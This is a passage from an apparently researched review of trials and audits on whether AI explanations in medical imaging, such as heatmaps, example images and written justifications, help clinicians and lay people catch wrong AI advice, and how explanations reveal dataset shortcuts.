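The marks clearly improved accuracy when the advice was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong. If the figures are taken at face value, marks would lead to more correct diagnoses overall whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. Physicians also accepted the AI's advice faster when they saw marks, whether or not it was correct, and did not seem to realize that the type of explanation had affected them. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the answers in both groups were wrong too. Neither explanation offered much protection, but we can't tell from the trial how many of these errors were due to the AI, because no group saw advice without an explanation or worked without advice.

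Example images did a little better in a study of ultrasound scans. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus. Seeing an AI model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding images of typical fetuses that the model had matched to the scan reduced it to 14.3 days, but that further drop could be due to chance. Some sonographers did worse with the images, so an explanation can harm some users even when the average error falls. In the skin disease trial by Xu and colleagues, which tested both heatmaps and similar images, clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

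### Why the results differ

| Trial | Source of the AI's errors | Explanation compared with | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Crude rules built into the model | AI alone | Accuracy up 1.5 points, possibly chance | Accuracy up 2.3 points, possibly chance |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Researchers shifted the category | AI alone, in an earlier phase | Unclear | Misled 18% of the time instead of 36% |
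| Rainey and colleagues | The network's own mistakes | No AI | No change | Accuracy down 3.5 points, possibly chance |
| Gaube and colleagues, head CT | Wrong in 20% of cases | AI alone | Less underreliance | No benefit reported |
| Prinster and colleagues | Simulated advice | Example images | Accuracy up 7.5 points | Accuracy down 2.5 points, possibly chance |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the trials disappears when correct and incorrect advice are considered separately. Marks on the image made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice in both of Gaube's trials and in Prinster and colleagues' trial. Only Pesapane and colleagues found a clear benefit when the advice was wrong, and in their trial the explanation may have contained information that the wrong output lacked. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps also contained a visible clue to the error, but participants had to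 work out that colour on bone was suspicious. A breast radiologist can notice the conflict between a reassuring category and a bright patch on a mass without knowing anything about AI. Expertise may therefore explain part of the difference between these two trials, along with the order of the phases.

Inexperienced readers seem to respond more strongly to explanations, as they do to AI advice itself, whether the effect is helpful or harmful. The less expert doctors gained most from marks on chest X-rays, and automation bias fell most among the most junior radiologists in Milan. But the performance of Rainey and colleagues' students also fell the most after they saw heatmaps on examinations that the network got wrong.

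Some trials have also made explanations look more useful than the evidence supports, because they compared unaided readers with readers given both a prediction and an explanation. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists judged breast ultrasound images alone, then revised their answers after seeing a cancer risk and matched example images together, so any improvement could have come from the risk figure. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) credits transparency in its title, and its four radiologists' accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points with AI. But they also saw the network's classification and level of certainty, and all four said that their trust came mainly from the certainty. When researchers measure the explanation's effect separately, it often adds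 little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap, so the heatmap added only 0.8 of the 6 percentage points gained.

Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design. They admit that this rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it would put the Milan trial in the high-risk group, and that trial is the only clear evidence here that heatmaps help clinicians reject wrong advice. A larger trial could settle the question fairly cheaply by repeating the Milan design with a network's own errors, the heatmaps it generated for them, and the phases in random order.

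Such a trial should also include cases in which the network missed disease. Most of these experiments provide little evidence about omission errors, because the marks pointed to something the AI had reported. Rainey and colleagues came closest to testing these errors, since their participants saw a heatmap on every image, including images of fractures the network had missed. When an examination contained an abnormality, the heatmaps made participants more likely to miss it.

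## Trials of written explanations, and the pooled evidence

Readers of a heatmap have to work out for themselves why an area matters. A written explanation gives the reason in words, which could make a wrong output easier to catch or more persuasive. Xu and colleagues tested this on 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Nature Medicine published the trial in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint, and the two main ones match those the lead author gave to Columbia DBMI when the article came out.

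### How the trial worked

Each participant diagnosed 12 photographs of skin, answering twice for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats. The first showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The second added a heatmap, the third added three similar images with the same diagnosis, and the fourth added a written explanation. In each format, some participants answered alone before they saw the AI's output, while the others answered with the output visible and again after it disappeared. The main results come from those who answered alone first, because only they gave an unaided answer to compare with the assisted one.

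A separate network made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the photograph and the network's diagnosis and told it to explain the diagnosis in a few bullet points, listing only signs it was certain of and saying nothing else. These instructions gave GPT-4V no way to indicate that a diagnosis was wrong. Each explanation was therefore an argument for the network's diagnosis, not an account of how the network had reached it. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

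### Members of the public

The lay participants decided whether each photograph showed an ordinary mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Half of the photographs showed melanoma, and the AI was right about 10 of each person's 12. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. Accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on ordinary moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which could be chance, so the AI mainly prevented false alarms.

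| Change in lay accuracy, in points | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Neither difference from the prediction alone is statistically clear (p = 0.18 when the AI was right, 0.11 when it was wrong). But the gap between the two columns was 34.5 points with written explanations and 23.2 without, and this 11.3-point widening is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). The preprint's main text gives the widening as 4.8 points, but that is exactly the difference between the two gains when the AI was right, so the analysis probably measured that difference instead of the widening.

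A rough estimate using the signal detection measures described earlier suggests that written explanations mainly made people more willing to follow advice, right or wrong, and did little to help them tell the two apart. The estimate assumes that people were right about 70% of the time on their own, whether or not the AI was right. On that assumption, with the prediction alone, they adopted about 28% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 21% of the wrong advice. With written explanations, they adopted 44% and 30%. Discrimination ($d'$) therefore rises from 0.24 to 0.37, while the response criterion ($c$) falls from 0.69 to 0.33, meaning that people agreed more readily. The small rise in discrimination may be noise, since each person saw only two wrong predictions.

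The written explanations still produced the highest average accuracy. By these figures, they would lose their advantage over the bare prediction only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, and at that level lay people would be more accurate with no AI than with either. However, this calculation counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and most patients would consider the missed melanoma worse.

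Three dermatologists also rated how correct and informative each explanation was, with only fair to moderate agreement. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained 9 to 12 points more from written explanations than from heatmaps or similar images. Written explanations had no such advantage when the explanations were good. People seem to have responded more to the presence of a fluent reason than to its content. Zewe's MIT News account of the trial, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, likewise reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

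Good explanations could do harm too. When the AI was wrong, well-rated written explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points more than well-rated heatmaps did (p = 0.03, one of many comparisons). Dermatologists could rate an explanation of a wrong diagnosis highly because GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often pointed to real but ambiguous features. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. A reader who checked the photograph could see some asymmetry, and would have become more confident in the wrong diagnosis if she didn't know how often harmless moles are asymmetric.

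Written explanations also made lay people's confidence match their accuracy less closely when the AI was wrong. One possible result, according to Columbia DBMI, is that a patient who has consulted a chatbot may arrive at a clinic convinced of a wrong diagnosis. The doctor then has to find the right diagnosis and argue against the wrong one.

### Were the physicians resilient?

The physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. The main analysis covers four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a type of skin lymphoma. Working alone, the physicians listed the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time and included it among their answers 16.1% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

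| Gain in physicians' accuracy, in points | First diagnosis | Any of three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| With heatmap | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| With similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| With written explanation | 17.7 | 36.9 |

The finding that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, which Zewe also reports, holds only for the first diagnosis. When all three answers count, physicians with heatmaps did best. The ranking could be due to chance. On the first diagnosis, physicians with written explanations did 8.1 points worse than those with the prediction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. Written explanations came last on both measures, so they may well have been less useful, but the trial was too small to establish this.

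When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist its errors, and call physicians' expertise a "cognitive firewall". They offer the plausible explanation that a physician compares the text with what she already knows, whereas a lay person may use it to form an opinion.

The evidence for this is weak because, as in Groh and colleagues' experiment, the physicians had few correct answers to lose. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. Even if all 153 had answered before seeing the AI's output, and were as accurate on these cases as on the rest, only about 44 of their first answers would have been right, or 11 per format. The real numbers were smaller, since many physicians saw the AI's output from the start. Lay people with written explanations lost about 30% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. If physicians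 had been as easy to mislead, they would have lost about three answers per format, and accuracy would have fallen by three or four points, too little for a trial of this size to detect reliably. When the AI was wrong, the confidence interval for the difference between written explanations and the bare prediction runs from 9 points worse to 15 points better.

Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. For example, a physician could first diagnose eczema in a patient with Lyme disease, then adopt the AI's wrong suggestion of pityriasis rosea, and her score would not change. Almost 90% of first answers were wrong, so this could have happened often. To find out, the researchers would need to count how many physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

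The evidence of underreliance was clearer. With the AI's help, physicians put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time and listed it somewhere about 60% of the time, although copying the AI would have given them about 79%. They evidently placed many correct suggestions second or third and left others out. Some of this caution is reasonable for a doctor who has never used the system. But giving little weight to all of the AI's suggestions would also protect physicians from the wrong ones, even if they had no special skill at spotting errors.

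The medical students did the same task as the physicians, which makes them a fairer comparison than lay people. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they misdiagnosed every case that the AI misdiagnosed. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). The share was also lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

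The definition can count people as deferential even if the AI never influenced them. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both of two such cases wrong, and so of counting as deferential. Students know less about skin disease and would fall into the group more often for that reason alone. The same problem affects the trial's other finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI (among lay people, 65.8% compared with 72.5%). Less skilled people may really defer more, and often they should, but the definition would produce some of this difference even if they didn't.

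### Confidence and trust

Written explanations raised the physicians' confidence by 3.5 points, more than any other format, even though they seemed to improve accuracy the least. But the correlation between how confident a physician was and how often she was right also rose, from 0.08 without AI to 0.49 with written explanations. This benefit remained when the AI was wrong.

This could be valuable, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about their own answers. But the result needs repeating, because a correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 implies a group of only about 26 physicians.

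Dermatologists have tested a system designed to explain its diagnoses of moles and melanomas in their own terms, using text and marked regions of the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that dermatologists trusted the system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it showed these explanations than when it gave only its diagnosis. Xu and colleagues cite the study as agreeing with their finding that the type of explanation made no clear difference to accuracy.

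In a more favourable follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked dermatologists' eyes while they worked and reported that explanations improved accuracy, possibly because text and marked regions complement each other. The text names a sign and the marking shows where to look for it, so a dermatologist can check the claim quickly, and unlike a lay person she knows how much the sign matters. Since the explanations combined the two, an improvement can't be credited to the text alone. A gain in average accuracy also doesn't show that dermatologists rejected more of the wrong advice.

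Trust is an even less useful measure. According to the title of a 2024 systematic review that Xu and colleagues cite, explanations can increase or decrease clinicians' trust. Neither change is good in itself, because doctors can rely on AI too much or too little.

None of the trials described here tested radiologists on the same AI output with and without a written explanation. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial read recommendations from a language model, but no group saw the errors without the accompanying text, so the trial can't show whether the text made the errors more convincing.

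Language models have also improved greatly since GPT-4V. A current model might flag a diagnosis that doesn't fit the photograph, but only if its instructions allow it. If they require it to defend the diagnosis regardless, a better model might write a more persuasive defence.

### Seeing the explanation first

In Xu and colleagues' trial, whether people saw the AI's output before or after forming their own opinion made no clear difference to their final accuracy. The averages differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and both differences could be due to chance. This isn't surprising with an AI that is right about 80% of the time, because what people gain by following it more when it is right offsets what they lose when it is wrong.

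Participants who saw the AI's output from the start hardly changed their answers once it disappeared. Lay participants' accuracy changed by only 0.2 points between their first and second answers. People had apparently formed an opinion with the AI's help and saw no reason to revise it, which is consistent with anchoring.

Seeing the output first also seemed to make people more deferential. The largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians with written explanations, and the lead author describes it in Columbia DBMI's article as "particularly strong deference". After adjustment for the physicians' characteristics, however, the increase was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.4 to 28.6. This estimate is based on roughly 40 physicians divided between the two orders. The supplement to the preprint reports no significant difference for physicians in any format.

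The evidence is better for lay people. In each of the four formats, seeing the output first raised the share of deferential participants by 7 to 10 percentage points after adjustment. None of these increases is significant alone, but four separate groups would be unlikely to show nearly the same increase by chance. Differences in skill can't easily explain the pattern, because the researchers assigned the order at random. Written explanations had the smallest increase, so there is little sign that text is especially dangerous when it comes first.

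### What the pooled studies show

Trials of explanations are often too small to detect modest effects, and a meta-analysis can partly solve this by combining them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 publications. In every study, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, and separate groups worked with and without explanations.

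Because the tasks varied, Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference,

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

where the $\bar{x}$ terms are the two groups' average accuracies and $s$ is how much individuals' accuracies typically vary within a group. If $s$ is 12 percentage points, for instance, a $g$ of 0.5 is a difference of 6 points.

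| Comparison | Pooled difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI with explanation, compared with no AI | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanation, compared with AI alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |

People did much better with an explained AI than with no AI, but almost all of the improvement came from the AI's prediction. Assuming the same 12-point spread, the explanation added about one percentage point. Even this may be too high, because the four studies at high risk of bias had an average effect of 0.28, and without them the pooled effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles (Schemmer et al., 2022) also found a small effect that could have been due to chance.

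Results varied considerably between studies, and a small average can hide large effects in both directions. Haag found that a few unusual results caused most of this variation. With five of them removed, the average was still 0.10 and the remaining studies largely agreed. Several experiments did find benefits. People judging whether wild mushrooms were edible made better decisions with explanations, for instance, and example images helped people notice when an AI was wrong about the fat content of meals.

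Only two of the 27 publications used medical tasks. In one, participants chose insulin doses for patients with diabetes. They relied more on the AI when it gave explanations, but their decisions were not clearly better. In the other, members of the public and a group with medical training diagnosed neurological disorders, and explanations did not consistently improve accuracy in either experiment. The remaining tasks included predicting whether borrowers would repay loans, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying bees.

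To avoid the effects of practice, Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as radiologists did in Pesapane and colleagues' mammography trial and Gaube and colleagues' head-scan trial. Haag compared feature attributions (including heatmaps), similar examples, and descriptions of what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, and found none clearly better than the others. The comparison did not include explanations written by language models.

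Haag's biggest limitation for the present question is that it pooled overall accuracy. None of the 33 studies contributes separate results for right and wrong advice, so the average can't show whether explanations reduce automation bias. In Xu and colleagues' trial, for example, written explanations increased lay participants' losses from wrong advice by almost half. In a pool like this one, the trial would still count as a modest success, because overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points more than with the prediction alone. With a less accurate AI, the same reactions would have counted as a failure. Haag could not test how far the AI's accuracy accounts for the differences between studies, because too few of them reported the necessary figures or varied enough.

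Haag's summaries of the individual publications do mention some results for wrong advice. In several experiments, people with explanations accepted more of the AI's advice whether or not it was right. An experiment with hotel reviews had a more hopeful result. People relied less on the software's wrong answers when it also highlighted words that counted against its answer than when it highlighted only supporting words, although overall accuracy did not clearly improve. In the skin trial, GPT-4V's instructions allowed it to give only supporting reasons. A written explanation that also listed the signs that did not fit might therefore have misled fewer people, and a trial could test this without changing the AI's predictions.

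Haag uses cognitive fit theory, which holds that information helps most when its form suits the task, to explain why no type of explanation is consistently best. The maze experiments fit this theory well, since a drawn route exposed the AI's errors and written directions did not. Finding a sign in an image is also a visual task, so a mark beside the sign may help more than a sentence about it. Words may be better for other parts of a diagnosis, such as explaining why a laboratory result makes one disease less likely than another.

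## Whether explanations reveal or reduce the effects of dataset imbalance

Developers can also use explanations to check, before any clinician uses a model, whether the features it associates with a rare condition are related to the disease.

### Audits of X-ray and skin models

Public X-rays of COVID-19 were scarce in 2020, so many developers took positive and negative images from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach to see what networks would learn from it. They used 408 X-rays of people with COVID-19, most cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could then use any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, as a shortcut,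 which is a cue that predicts the label without being a sign of disease.

The networks did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Heatmaps suggested why, often highlighting the side markers, arrows drawn on the published images, and the image edges. To check this, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size.

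The test on Spanish X-rays had already exposed the failure, so the heatmaps mainly helped find its cause. But a test at a second hospital can't expose a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning also differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data, so some of the remaining performance was probably spurious. This supports using explanations alongside outside tests. The researchers also knew how the data had been put together, which helped them guess what to look for.

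A heatmap can point to a side marker, but it is less useful when the shortcut is a colour or texture that covers the whole image. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used counterfactual images to audit five melanoma classifiers, including two smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, whose journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). For each skin photograph, a generative model made two altered versions, one that a classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which was which, recorded the differences in thousands of these pairs.

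All five classifiers relied heavily on how dark the mole was, which dermatologists also consider. Most also responded to a pink tint across the image, which probably reflects lighting or camera settings. The researchers confirmed the tint's effect by adding it to 20,260 images. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign, and another rated them as more malignant. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, says heatmaps are not suited to features like these, which overlap and differ in texture and tone.

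The audit also found a possible effect of imbalance. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the mole, most noticeably for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. Counterfactual images can't separate skin tone from lighting, but they gave the researchers a specific problem to investigate without anyone having to suspect it first.

This method also needs many images. The researchers trained their generative models on collections of 20,260 and 889 images, but not on a third collection of 282 images, which included more skin tones and rare diseases. Without a generative model for that collection, the audit was least able to examine the kinds of images on which all five classifiers performed poorly.

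### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on shortcuts they had planted. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays in the pre-puberty category, then trained networks to sort X-rays into five bone-age categories. When they added the tag to X-rays from other categories, the networks classified most of them as pre-puberty. The heatmaps clearly highlighted the tag on tagged images but were much less informative on untagged ones. A developer who doesn't suspect a problem may look only at untagged images.

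The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. The researchers scored each heatmap on how closely it matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. Four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, but still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for networks that ignored it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the network was using it.

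In a second test, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier had a planted shortcut, people who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. With any of three types of explanation, the median fell to 3, so explanations created some doubt but did not lead people to reject the classifier. One type also lowered the rating of a sound classifier to 3. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, only explanations based on named concepts lowered the faulty classifier's median rating to 2.

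Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the explanations may contain more information than people can see. For each of three shortcuts planted in pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on the shortcut and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which kind of network a single explanation came from. It was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% of the time with lists of the training images that had most influenced the output, compared with 50% for guessing. But training the classifier required networks already known to have the shortcut, which developers looking for an unknown problem don't have.

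Developers can also test the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, someone has to think of each property before a network can test for it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a broader check that selects suspicious images for people to review before training. The paper also notes that adding more data does not necessarily remove shortcuts.

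### Explanations for rare conditions and small patient groups

Explanations may themselves be less reliable for patients who are scarce in the data. The agreement between a complex model and the simpler one that LIME or a similar method fits to it is called fidelity. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below the average:

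$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F - F_j)$$

where $F$ is the share of all people for whom the two models give the same answer, and $F_j$ is the share in group $j$.

The largest gap between average fidelity and fidelity for the worst-served group was 21.4 percentage points, for LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. A gap like this is easy to miss in an average. If the worst-served group made up 5% of the students, the average would be only about one point below the fidelity for everyone else.

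The only medical dataset covered 21,139 intensive care patients, and the task was to predict death. Fidelity, or how well the simpler model reproduced the complex model's classifications, differed between men and women by at most 2.2 points when the researchers measured simple agreement. When they used AUROC instead, one gap reached 8.1 points. Most patients survive, so two models can agree about nearly everyone and still disagree about many of the patients in danger.

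It isn't clear that these gaps arise because some groups have less data. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the smallest, and gaps remained after Balagopalan and colleagues trained the complex models on equal numbers from each group. Oversampling the smaller groups when fitting the explanations reduced some gaps but substantially increased one. They left the effect of class imbalance to later research.

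*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) studies class imbalance more directly, though it did not test images. It reports that SHAP can give unreliable explanations of models built on imbalanced clinical data, and proposes using balanced samples. The choice of sample matters because SHAP explains how a patient's prediction differs from the average prediction in a background sample. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk. If the average is 1% in an ordinary sample, her attributions add up to +29 percentage points. If the average is 40% in a balanced sample, they add up to −10, so the same test results now appear to lower her risk overall. Both explanations can be correct, since they compare her with different people. Explanations based on a balanced sample may be more plausible without being more faithful to the model.

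Some image networks, like those described earlier, have an exact link between the heatmap and the score, and this link holds for rare conditions as well as common ones. If such a network has learned the wrong signs of a rare disease, its heatmap will show where it detected them.

A gap in heatmap quality between groups may have nothing to do with imbalance. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) compared heatmaps for 1,345 mammogram images with cancer, 632 of them from women with dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or next to the cancer in 44% of the dense-breast images and 58% of the others. The two groups were similar in size, so a shortage of images can't easily explain this. Dense breasts more often contained calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that the heatmaps located poorly. After adjusting for this and other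 differences between the cases, Jaheen found that the gap shrank from 14.1 points to 7.6 and was no longer statistically significant when corrected for the number of tests. The networks also relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so part of the problem probably lay in the networks and not in the maps.

None of these studies compared the faithfulness of heatmaps for rare and common conditions in the same network. To show that scarcity caused any difference, researchers would need to remove training images of one condition step by step and measure the heatmaps' faithfulness each time.

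### Training with radiologists' gaze

Information about where to look may be more useful during training than on a clinician's screen. In *GazeLT*, Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of radiologists' eye movements to train a chest X-ray model. They reasoned that radiologists first look at obvious abnormalities and later notice incidental ones, some of which are rare. In one example, attention went first to a collapsed part of the lung and later to a hiatal hernia.

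The researchers divided each recording into four equal periods and turned each period into maps of where the radiologist had looked. They trained two "teacher" networks to match these maps, then froze them and trained a "student" network to classify X-rays. The student's loss combined LDAM, the margin method for rare classes described earlier, with a penalty for differing from the teachers:

$$L = L_{\text{LDAM}} - \lambda \ln \sum_i \sqrt{s_i\,t_i}$$

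Here $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the shares of the student's and the teachers' feature activity at position $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two patterns match. Once trained, the student needs only the X-ray.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested GazeLT on NIH and MIMIC-CXR images. Tail classes had fewer than 100 training patients, and the test sets below contained equal numbers of each finding.

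| Accuracy | NIH, common findings | NIH, tail classes | MIMIC-CXR, common findings | MIMIC-CXR, tail classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDAM | 41.0% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
| LDAM with deferred re-weighting | 41.0% | 30.8% | 44.7% | 31.1% |
| Classifier retraining | 43.3% | 30.0% | 49.0% | 36.7% |
| GazeLT | 40.4% | 41.7% | 48.0% | 48.9% |

GazeLT beat the best other method on tail classes by 10.9 points on NIH images and 12.2 on MIMIC-CXR images. These gains are large but rest on few cases. Judging from the published percentages, each finding had about 30 test images, so GazeLT correctly classified 13 more tail images out of 120 on NIH and 11 more out of 90 on MIMIC-CXR. The paper reports p-values below 0.001, but in a simple comparison of these counts, each gain is less than two standard errors. On test sets with realistic proportions of each finding, GazeLT's average accuracy across findings,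 compared with that of classifier retraining, was 2.1 points higher for NIH images and 0.4 points lower for MIMIC-CXR images.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from the gaze recordings, because the student learned from two additional pretrained networks and the researchers did not test the same teachers without gaze data. They chose four time periods after comparing results on the NIH test set, which may have slightly inflated the score. With eight periods, tail accuracy fell to 27.5%, below that of classifier retraining.

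Still, gaze recordings could plausibly help because they can indicate where on an X-ray a radiologist saw air in the wrong place, while a label records only that it is there. An explanation shown to a clinician adds no such information, because the software calculates it from the patient's image and an already trained network. If the training set contained no atypical cases of a disease, the explanation can't supply the missing signs. It can help only if someone notices a problem and then collects more cases, corrects the labels or removes a shortcut.

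### Reporting sensitivity for each condition

A simpler option is to tell clinicians how often the software misses each condition. Pham and colleagues recommend reporting missed cases per 100 true cases for each condition and patient group, along with the number of cases tested, the uncertainty, the rule for setting thresholds and the extra work from false alarms. Similarly, for AI in general, Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging but would rather have scientific communities certify how well a system performs.

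These figures would help most when the software reports nothing, which is where heatmaps help least. A negative result multiplies the odds of disease by

$$\frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumomediastinum, and software with 99% specificity doesn't flag it. If the software's evidence is independent of hers and its sensitivity is 90%, the probability falls to about 2.5%. If its sensitivity is 13%, close to the average for tail findings in Pham and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test before they lowered the thresholds, the probability falls only to about 18%. In the second case, she should give the missing flag almost no weight and rely on what she can see.

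However, sensitivity is an average over many patients, so she can't tell from it whether the software has missed something in this patient. Sensitivity is also hard to measure for rare conditions. With the new thresholds, Pham and colleagues' model missed none of the 16 cases of interstitial lung disease in the VinDr-CXR test set, but the true miss rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Many combinations of condition and patient group had five cases or fewer, too few for a useful estimate. Hospitals could pool their cases, but the figures would apply only if they used the same model and thresholds on similar patients.

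Pham and colleagues did not test whether such figures change clinicians' decisions, and neither did any of the trials of explanations described earlier. It is therefore unknown whether a radiologist who reads that the software misses 87 in 100 cases of a condition would search the image more carefully, or would stop noticing the figure after a few weeks. A trial could test this by showing clinicians the same outputs with a heatmap, with the software's sensitivity for the relevant conditions, or with neither. It would need to include enough cases in which the software missed a rare condition to measure omission errors.

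## Other safeguards compared: reading order, abstention, warnings and nudges

Hospitals can also change when clinicians see the AI's output, whether they see it at all, and what they learn about its reliability. Like explanations, these safeguards work if clinicians make fewer errors when the AI is wrong and keep most of the benefit when it is right.

### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people form a general view of how good the AI is and follow that, rarely studying each suggestion and its explanation. Cognitive forcing functions, such as the checklists and diagnostic time-outs already used in medicine, interrupt this habit at the moment of decision.

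Researchers tested three safeguards on 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, made a suggestion and explained it. To see the suggestion, people had to click a button in one version, give their own answer first in another, and wait 30 seconds in the third.

| Correct ingredient chosen | Questions the AI got wrong | All questions |
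|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion and explanation with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did far worse than those with no AI. Judging from the overall figures, it also lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' interpretation of the experiment, that forcing also reduced reliance on correct suggestions. By this rough arithmetic, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

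People found the forcing versions more complex. Those who liked or trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose software based on staff preference could pick the wrong design. A 30-second wait per X-ray would also add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays.

It is uncertain whether the benefit extends to medical decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

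### Answering before seeing the output

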